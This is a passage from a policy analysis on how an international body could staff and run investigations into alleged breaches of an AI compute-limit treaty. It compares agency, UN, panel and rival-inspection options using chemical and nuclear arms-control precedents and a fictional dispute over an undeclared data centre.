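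Governments could afford to pay more, since twenty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year. It may be harder to persuade member states to let a young engineer earn several times as much as the inspector leading the team. Britain's AI Security Institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to civil service pay, according to its *Careers* page. Most of its offers still fall between £65,000 and £145,000, so it must be attracting people partly with the work itself.

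Andersson Sundén and colleagues also blame the OPCW's seven-year limit on service for a brain drain, but member states have loosened the limit. Under OPCW (2023), up to ten people at a time could stay for as many as three extra years. In November 2024 members allowed the organisation to rehire former inspectors, and under OPCW (2025) former staff could fill up to 20 positions, normally after three years away. In July 2025 the OPCW reported that rehiring inspectors had noticeably improved its work, though the limit still made it hard to keep the right mix of specialists.

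The IAEA has a similar rule. Its *Professional staff* says that service normally lasts at most seven years, so that countries get their trained nationals back and the agency gets fresh knowledge. Exceptions seem common, because in June 2025 the agency expected only 360 of its 1,136 regular professional staff to leave within seven years through retirement or a final contract. A strict limit would require all of them to leave in that time, though the forecast may omit people whose last contract has not started yet.

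A limit on length of service might help an AI agency. If AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, an engineer who stayed for seven years would be outside the industry for at least three such changes. Interviewing skills would not become outdated in the same way. An agency could therefore offer short contracts to model specialists and long ones to team leaders. Former IAEA safeguards chief Pierre Goldschmidt proposed something similar for nuclear inspectors, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010). Under his proposal, new staff would choose between the existing contracts and open-ended ones that the agency could end with notice.

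Slow hiring would make investigators' knowledge of AI less current. The IAEA takes six to nine months on average to fill a post after applications close. If AI investigators were hired at that pace and then trained for six months, their knowledge could be more than a year old before their first inspection.

### Where the expertise is now

**Permanent employees.** The IAEA and OPCW have the largest pool of people who know how to inspect, and their treaties give them rights of access that no AI body has. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the OPCW's inspectorate at about 100 people. Very few of them would know how to read a training log. Permanent staff are not allowed to take instructions from governments, but an inspector in her last year needs another job, so she may not want to offend her home government or a company that could hire her. The IAEA moves inspectors between divisions, partly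 to keep them impartial.

**Government AI security institutes** are one possible source. Britain's has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release, according to the AI Security Institute's *About*. It has about as many technical staff as the OPCW has inspectors. The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that the government announced another £120 million in October 2026. The institute's published research covers subjects such as cyber misuse, safeguards and control of AI systems, which would help investigators test a model but not count chips in an undeclared data hall. It also relies on close collaboration with AI companies for privileged access, and a company might cooperate less after the institute had helped to accuse it.

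The institute's leadership shows its conflict of interest. Its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, whom the government appointed vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Both are excellently qualified to advise a British prime minister, but China would see them as tied to an American ally's intelligence service and an American company.

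**Independent evaluators.** Organisations such as METR have the most direct experience of investigating misbehaving AI agents, and they can hire good people from AI companies. In The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, Josh Engels said he left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in 2026, after turning down Anthropic and OpenAI, because he thought the stakes were so high. But evaluators' teams can be tiny, and only three people investigated the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators also have a reason to go easy on their hosts if they need to be invited back.

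Evaluators can also move to a competitor. Virtue AI, a security start-up, had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and an American government standards body before Meta hired its team in June 2026. Meta let the team go about four months later, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. No one has suggested that the team passed on secrets. But if it had investigated OpenAI that May, it would have been working for OpenAI's rival a month later.

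AI companies could second engineers to the investigating body. These engineers would have the most current knowledge and would keep their company salaries, which would solve the pay problem. The British institute already has secondees. But an engineer from the accused company would have a reason to protect it, and one from a competitor could gain from a damaging finding or a stolen technique. Engineers may also still own company shares after leaving, which makes these conflicts of interest worse.

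A company might also punish an employee who was too helpful to investigators. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, they warned that the dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). Their account is not neutral, because they were in a dispute with OpenAI, but a seconded engineer would still need a guarantee that she could return to her job.

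### Why excluding the two sides is not enough

A nuclear agency could easily copy the OPCW's ban on inspectors from the accusing and accused states. In June 2025 the IAEA had 98 American and 39 Chinese professional staff, so excluding both nationalities would have left 999 of 1,136. In a dispute between the United States and China over AI, the same rule would probably exclude most people who have trained a model near the frontier.

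It would also miss some important conflicts of interest. It would allow a Canadian who had spent five years at OpenAI to join the team but exclude an American who taught computer security in Nairobi.

Treaty membership could shrink the pool further. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, only citizens of member states may serve as inspectors (copy at acts.co.za). If an AI treaty had the same rule and the United States stayed out, the agency could not hire American engineers.

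### What would help

Naming investigators in advance, as the UN does with its roster, lets governments object before anyone knows who will be accused. Each investigator could declare past employers, shares and research funding, and update the declaration every year. Visas also need to be arranged in advance. OPCW members must give inspectors two-year visas, but by May 2025 only 144 of the 193 members had issued or promised them or required no visa. Another 29 gave visas for a year or less, and 20 had not supplied usable information.

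States will want the right to reject individual investigators, but allowing too many rejections would let them remove all the competent people. Suppose a list of 50 includes eight who have trained large models. A state with ten rejections could remove all eight and leave a team that could count chips but not interpret a log. If each side could reject only two people per skill, at least four of the eight would remain. States should make their rejections when the list is drawn up, because a state has much more to gain from rejecting someone once it has been accused.

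A mixed team with a leader from a third country could use American and Chinese engineers without having to trust either. One engineer from each country would study the same records separately and write down their conclusions before comparing them. If both found a forbidden run, the accused state would have trouble calling the result biased. If they disagreed, the team could at least report which log entry or measurement they disagreed about.

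Cooling-off periods are more useful after an investigation than before it. A two-year gap between leaving an AI company and becoming an investigator would reduce an engineer's loyalty to the old employer, but the engineer could fall up to four cycles of AI progress behind. A one-year ban on joining a competitor of the accused company after the investigation would protect that company's secrets while they were most valuable. Somebody would have to pay the investigator for that year, or few engineers with other offers would accept the terms.

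Joint exercises can test both skill and bias. The OPCW has trained 13 inspectors with live chemical agents on complex scenarios, including challenge inspections. In an AI version, the organisers could hide a training run among ordinary work in a borrowed data centre and see which teams found it. They could also give two teams identical logs, one set labelled as American and the other as Chinese. If the teams reached different conclusions, the organisers could repeat the test with the labels swapped. No government has announced an exercise like this.

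### How the options compare on expertise

The ratings below are inferences from other fields.

| Option | Knowledge of current AI | Inspection practice | Experience as a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI agency | Fades unless it keeps hiring | Strong after a few years | Strong |
| UN mechanism | Good if the roster is up to date | Uneven | Limited to exercises |
| Panel for one dispute | Potentially the best | Often weak | Usually none |
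| Rival inspection | Strong in the United States and China | Strong if arms inspectors join the team | Strong within each national team |

An agency's inspectors would know each other's strengths and remember what went wrong on the last visit, but they might not recognise a new training method. Specialists called in for one case might recognise it at once but need the first week to agree on who was in charge. The agency's weakness is easier to correct, because it can hire a specialist in AI models for a month, while a new panel can't gain years of shared experience in that time.

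The UN's best-known investigation, in Syria in 2013, relied on permanent staff from other organisations. Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW at the time, recalled that the team had nine OPCW inspectors and three World Health Organization experts, all of whom had volunteered (Uzumcu (2024)). The UN could call them in quickly because those organisations had already trained and employed them, but it would have no comparable AI inspectorate to borrow from.

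A small permanent group could fill that gap without becoming a full agency. Ten to 15 people with experience in forensics, data centres and inspections could train together, keep the list of model specialists current and lead the team for each dispute. They could serve a UN mechanism or a panel as easily as an agency. Paying 15 of them at the IAEA's rate for senior inspectors would cost about $2.4 million a year, excluding benefits, equipment and travel.

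## How would the four options handle the same accusation?

In this fictional dispute, states A and B have joined an AI agreement that, like the MIRI draft, bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. A's satellites spot a windowless building in B with far more cooling than an office needs. Power data suggest that it has drawn a steady 10 megawatts for 12 days, roughly what 10,000 H100-equivalents would use. A accuses B of training a model above the limit. B says it uses the building to run weather forecasts.

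With that many chips, B would need about 28 hours to reach the limit, so it could complete ten forbidden runs in 12 days. B can also stop as soon as it hears of the accusation.

B's explanation is plausible, because weather services do use AI chips, and it is fairly easy to test. A weather centre issues dated forecasts, so B could hand over 12 days of them without letting anyone in. Investigators could then ask B to repeat one forecast while they measured the computing it took. Suppose each forecast takes 5,000 chip-hours and B made four a day. The forecasts would account for 240,000 of the 2.88 million chip-hours available. B would still have to explain the other 2.64 million, and a forbidden run needs only about 280,000.

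Scher and colleagues' draft would ban an unmonitored cluster of this size whatever it computes, so B would be in breach even if it was telling the truth. Inspectors could count the servers in an afternoon, but they might never find out what the chips had done. A would therefore do better to accuse B of hiding the site and add the training run as a second charge. B's best defence would be that the building contains ordinary processors unsuited to AI, which inspectors could check by opening a few cabinets.

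### From accusation to report

The table assumes that B lets investigators in but takes as long as the rules allow. Brackets show where each interval comes from. The MIRI draft sets no deadline for the inspectors' work or their report, so the agency column uses the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadlines for both.

| Stage | International AI agency | UN mechanism | Panel for one dispute | Rival inspection |
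|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a decision | 5 days for B to explain (draft text), 2 for the council to vote (assumed) | 1 day (UN guidelines) | 20 days to choose the panel (trade treaty text) | No time, if A already has a right to visit (assumed) |
| Getting in | 1 day (draft text) | 2 days to set out (UN guidelines), 1 to travel (assumed) | Part of the 28 days below | 32 hours' notice (New START text), 1 day to reach the site (assumed) |
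| Investigating and writing | 3.5 days on site and 3 to write (treaty text), 1 to travel home (assumed) | 22 days (precedent: Syria, 2013) | 28 days (precedent: Hugging Face, 2026) | 3 days on site (precedent: Kumchang-ri, 1999), 4 to travel and write (assumed) |
| **Total** | **About 16 days** | **26 days** | **48 days** | **About 9 days** |
| A slow real case | 51 days, without entry (North Korea, 1993) | 179 days (Syria, 2013) | 383 days (Syria, 2015–16) | About 9 months before the visit (Kumchang-ri, 1998–99) |

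Rival inspection looks fastest, but only because the table gives A a right to visit undeclared sites. Without that right, A would have to bargain, as the United States did for months over the tunnels at Kumchang-ri. New START's 32 hours applied to listed bases. But according to Wasil and colleagues, the original START treaty allowed short-notice inspections of suspect activities, so rivals have accepted something similar before.

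The panel's 48 days begin only when B accepts a panel. The 28-day precedent also comes from a favorable case, because OpenAI had invited its investigators.

The 26-day figure for the UN mechanism applies only if its mandate covers limits on training. A mandate limited to damage in other countries would not cover this dispute. The United Nations guidelines also let the Secretary-General decline a case when too much time has passed, so B could argue that a 28-hour run had left nothing to find. But the guidelines also tell the Secretary-General to ask the host government to preserve the site, which here would include the logs, and B could receive that request a day after the accusation.

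On the OPCW's timetable, as given on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, an agency would take about 13 days to produce a preliminary report if the team needed a day to travel each way. B could keep inspectors at the gate much longer than under the MIRI draft, but A would not have to wait for an explanation or a vote in favour. If A didn't wait for an explanation under the MIRI draft either, the agency could report in about 11 days.

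A may be unwilling to wait that long. The United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites a week after the chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018, before any international team had reported. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argued that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. On the 13-day timetable, a request made on the day of the attack would have produced a preliminary report six days after the bombing.

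A government that feared a dangerous new model might be even less patient. Inspectors could help by sending a one-line message from the site, stating only whether it held more than 16 H100-equivalents. On the table's assumptions, A could have that answer on day 3 from its own officials, on day 4 from a UN team and on day 8 from an agency. The existing rules don't provide for such a message, but it would be simple to add.

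### Who could stop it

| Stage | International AI agency (MIRI draft) | UN mechanism | Panel for one dispute | Rival inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The United States or China, as council members | No state, but the Secretary-General can decline | B, or a permanent member if the Security Council has to create the panel | B, unless A has a right to visit |
| Choice of team | A or B | B, by refusing visas | A or B, unless an outsider chooses | B, by refusing visas |
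| Entry | B, by breaking the agreement | B | B | B |
| Continuation | B, by obstructing, and perhaps the United States or China | B, by withdrawing its cooperation | A or B, or a permanent member if the Security Council has to renew the mandate | A or B, by suspending the arrangement |
| Publication | Probably the United States or China | No state | Depends on the terms | No state, because A can publish its own findings |

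B can refuse to admit investigators under all four options, so the options differ mainly in who else can stop an investigation. No other state can stop one under the UN mechanism. No other state could do so alone at an agency that adopts the OPCW's voting rule, which requires three-quarters of the council to block an inspection.

The MIRI draft is oddly weak on sharing results. Its inspectors report to the Executive Council, and the state that requested the inspection has no right to see what they found. If A has no seat on the Council, it could request an inspection, approve the team and never read the report. The draft could fix this by adopting the rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, which requires the director-general to send the final report promptly to the accuser, the accused, the council and every other member.

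### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose B sits on the council that has to approve the inspection. Under the MIRI draft, B's no vote on day 7 blocks the inspection. Under the OPCW's rule, B has no vote, and the 13-day timetable still holds. B's seat does not affect the UN mechanism or rival inspection, because neither depends on a council. It affects a panel only if the same council has to create it.

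If B instead had no seat but had an ally with a veto in the Security Council, the ally could end a panel that needed the Security Council's approval, as Russia did over Syria. It could not stop the Secretary-General or an agency with the OPCW's rule from investigating, though it could block UN sanctions afterwards. Under the MIRI draft, China could block the inspection if it were the ally, but Russia could not unless it had joined the Executive Council. The ally might also frighten A out of making the accusation, a problem that Andersson Sundén and colleagues want to solve with automatic triggers.

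If the building belongs to B's army, B's weather forecasting explanation is still plausible, because armies need forecasts too, and B has a much better reason to keep people out. Scher and colleagues accept that military data centres may need less intrusive monitoring, and admit that other members may find this unfair. But these sites would still need some monitoring, so an undeclared military cluster would be just as much a breach as a civilian one.

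An agency would handle a military site better than a UN team or a panel, because it would already have rules on managed access when the dispute began, while the other two would have to negotiate access to each room. Rival inspection might also work better than expected. New START's inspectors worked at nuclear weapons sites, which are among the most sensitive military sites, and both governments accepted this because the visits were reciprocal. B's generals might admit A's officers to a computing centre in return for visiting a similar one in A.

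Finally, suppose A is a small state without satellites, and its evidence consists of a defector's account and a few commercial photographs. Rival inspection is close to useless here, because A may have no engineers to send and no data centre that B wants to see in return. B could also ignore a request for a panel, unless the agreement creates one automatically.

An agency with the OPCW's rules would give A the same right to an inspection as a great power has. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could add its own analysis to A's limited evidence, but the United States and China would both have to approve the inspection. The UN mechanism probably suits a small accuser best. Any member can make a report, and the guidelines let the Secretary-General use information from other members, so a country with satellites could help A without accusing B itself.

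### The four tests side by side

| Option | Speed | Technical expertise | Confidentiality | Resistance to veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI agency | About two weeks if nobody obstructs, because the staff and rules already exist | Inspectors have practice, but their knowledge of new models fades | Strict rules bind the staff, but one organisation holds every member's secrets | Weak if the accused can vote on the inspection, much stronger under the OPCW's rule |
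| UN mechanism | Under a month with a willing host, six months or more with a reluctant one | Depends on an up-to-date roster, and the team has rarely worked together | Several laboratories may need the same sensitive files | No state can block the decision to investigate, but the accused can refuse entry |
| Panel for one dispute | Slow to start, because someone has to create it | Can recruit the specialists that the case needs | Few people see the secrets, on terms the accused helps to write | Weak unless it forms automatically and keeps its mandate until it reports |
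| Rival inspection | Days if a right to visit exists, months if it does not | Strong if both countries have leading AI industries | Worst for the accused state's secrets, best for the accuser's sources | No outsider can block it, but either government can end it |

### Combining the options

A could visit B first and keep the agency in reserve, which would spare B a formal accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members arrange inspections among themselves by mutual consent without giving up their other rights. If A's engineers found only weather computers, the matter would probably end there, as it did at Kumchang-ri.

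Suppose the two sides had ten days for the visit, after which A could go straight to the agency. Under the MIRI draft, the agency would then report on about day 21, five days later than if A had gone to the agency first. The delay is tolerable, but B would have had ten days to clean up the site before the agency's team inspected it. B could also claim that A's engineers had tampered with the logs. B should therefore give the agency a hash of its logs before A's team arrives.

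Without the time limit on the visit, A and B could bargain indefinitely. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can call a special session of all members if its doubts remain 60 days after it asked the council for clarification, or sooner if the doubts are urgent. In 60 days, B could complete about 50 forbidden runs on 10,000 chips.

An agency could also call on a roster of outside specialists. The OPCW's council can ask the director-general to set up a group of experts to study the available information and report the facts. These experts can come from outside the organisation if it has no suitable staff. But the people who enter the site on a challenge inspection must be chosen from its routine inspectors.

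An AI agency could divide the work in the same way. Permanent staff would count the chips and secure the records, and outside engineers would study the records in a guarded room. The agency would get current knowledge of AI without letting a competitor's former employee walk around the data centre. But A and B would probably argue over the engineers' names and past employers. The engineers' work would also come after the visit, so if they needed a week, the agency's report would arrive on about day 23 instead of day 16.

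In another combination, the agency establishes what happened and a panel decides who was responsible. Suppose inspectors establish that a private company trained a forbidden model in the building, and B's government says it knew nothing. The agency could stop there and leave the rest to the panel. Investigators in Syria divided the work in much the same way, but the OPCW does not always separate the two questions. Inspectors working under Article IX of the convention also investigate whether a member state used chemical weapons, according to the International Peace Institute (2017).

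Splitting the investigation might persuade B to let the first team in, because that team could not blame B's government. But the panel would need its own mandate and staff, and B's ally might get a chance to veto the panel. A would save months if the agency could answer both questions from the start, provided B still let the inspectors in.

An agency could run any meters that supplied evidence, even if a panel did the investigating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectorates used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Meters would help little at B's undeclared building, which has none, but they could still show whether 10,000 chips had gone missing from B's declared sites.

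The agency could also resolve the accusation with less confrontation. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the OPCW has dealt with members' shortcomings through informal clarification, technical assistance and council decisions that set specific targets. If B really is using the cluster to forecast the weather, the agency's engineers could help it register the cluster and install a meter. But a guilty B would gladly accept the same help, because it could keep its forbidden model, so the agency should insist on checking the old logs before it closes the case.

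### Should a refusal of access count as evidence?

If B turns the inspectors away, under the existing rules the refusal goes on record but doesn't count as proof. The OPCW's inspectors must report how much access they received and whether B refused to admit an observer from A. Under the MIRI draft, turning away inspectors sent by the Executive Council would be a breach in itself, but not proof of a training run.

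A refusal is stronger evidence of guilt when an innocent state would rarely refuse the same request. Suppose other governments initially think there is a 50% chance that B is guilty. The percentages in the middle two columns are guesses, chosen only to show the arithmetic.

| What B refuses | Chance that a guilty B would refuse | Chance that an innocent B would refuse | Chance of guilt after the refusal |
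|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to a military site | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Full access to a civilian site | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| One neutral inspector counting chips | 80% | 10% | 89% |

B might have good reasons to keep foreigners out of an army building, so outsiders would learn almost nothing from a refusal to give full access. Refusing to provide a chip count or last week's weather forecasts would look very suspicious, because B would struggle to explain it. Investigators who meet a refusal should therefore keep making smaller requests and record each answer.

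The agreement should probably treat a refusal of entry as a separate breach with its own penalty, such as a halt to chip imports until B opens the site. If a refusal counted as proof of guilt, A could demand entry to B's most secret base, knowing that B would say no, and win without any evidence. But if refusing carried no penalty, a guilty state would always refuse.

The penalty for refusing access would have to be about as bad for B as being caught, or a guilty B would still refuse. An innocent B with real military secrets would then face a heavy penalty for protecting them, so it would need a more limited form of access that it could safely accept.

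Investigators can sometimes make a case without relying on the refusal, as the OPCW's attribution team did against Syria in 2020. That was the first time the organisation's staff had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

Satellite images, power data and chip sales records might be enough to support a charge that B hid a large cluster, but they could not show what the chips had computed. B's refusal would be most of the evidence for the charge of forbidden training, so a careful agency would say only that it could not verify B's compliance.
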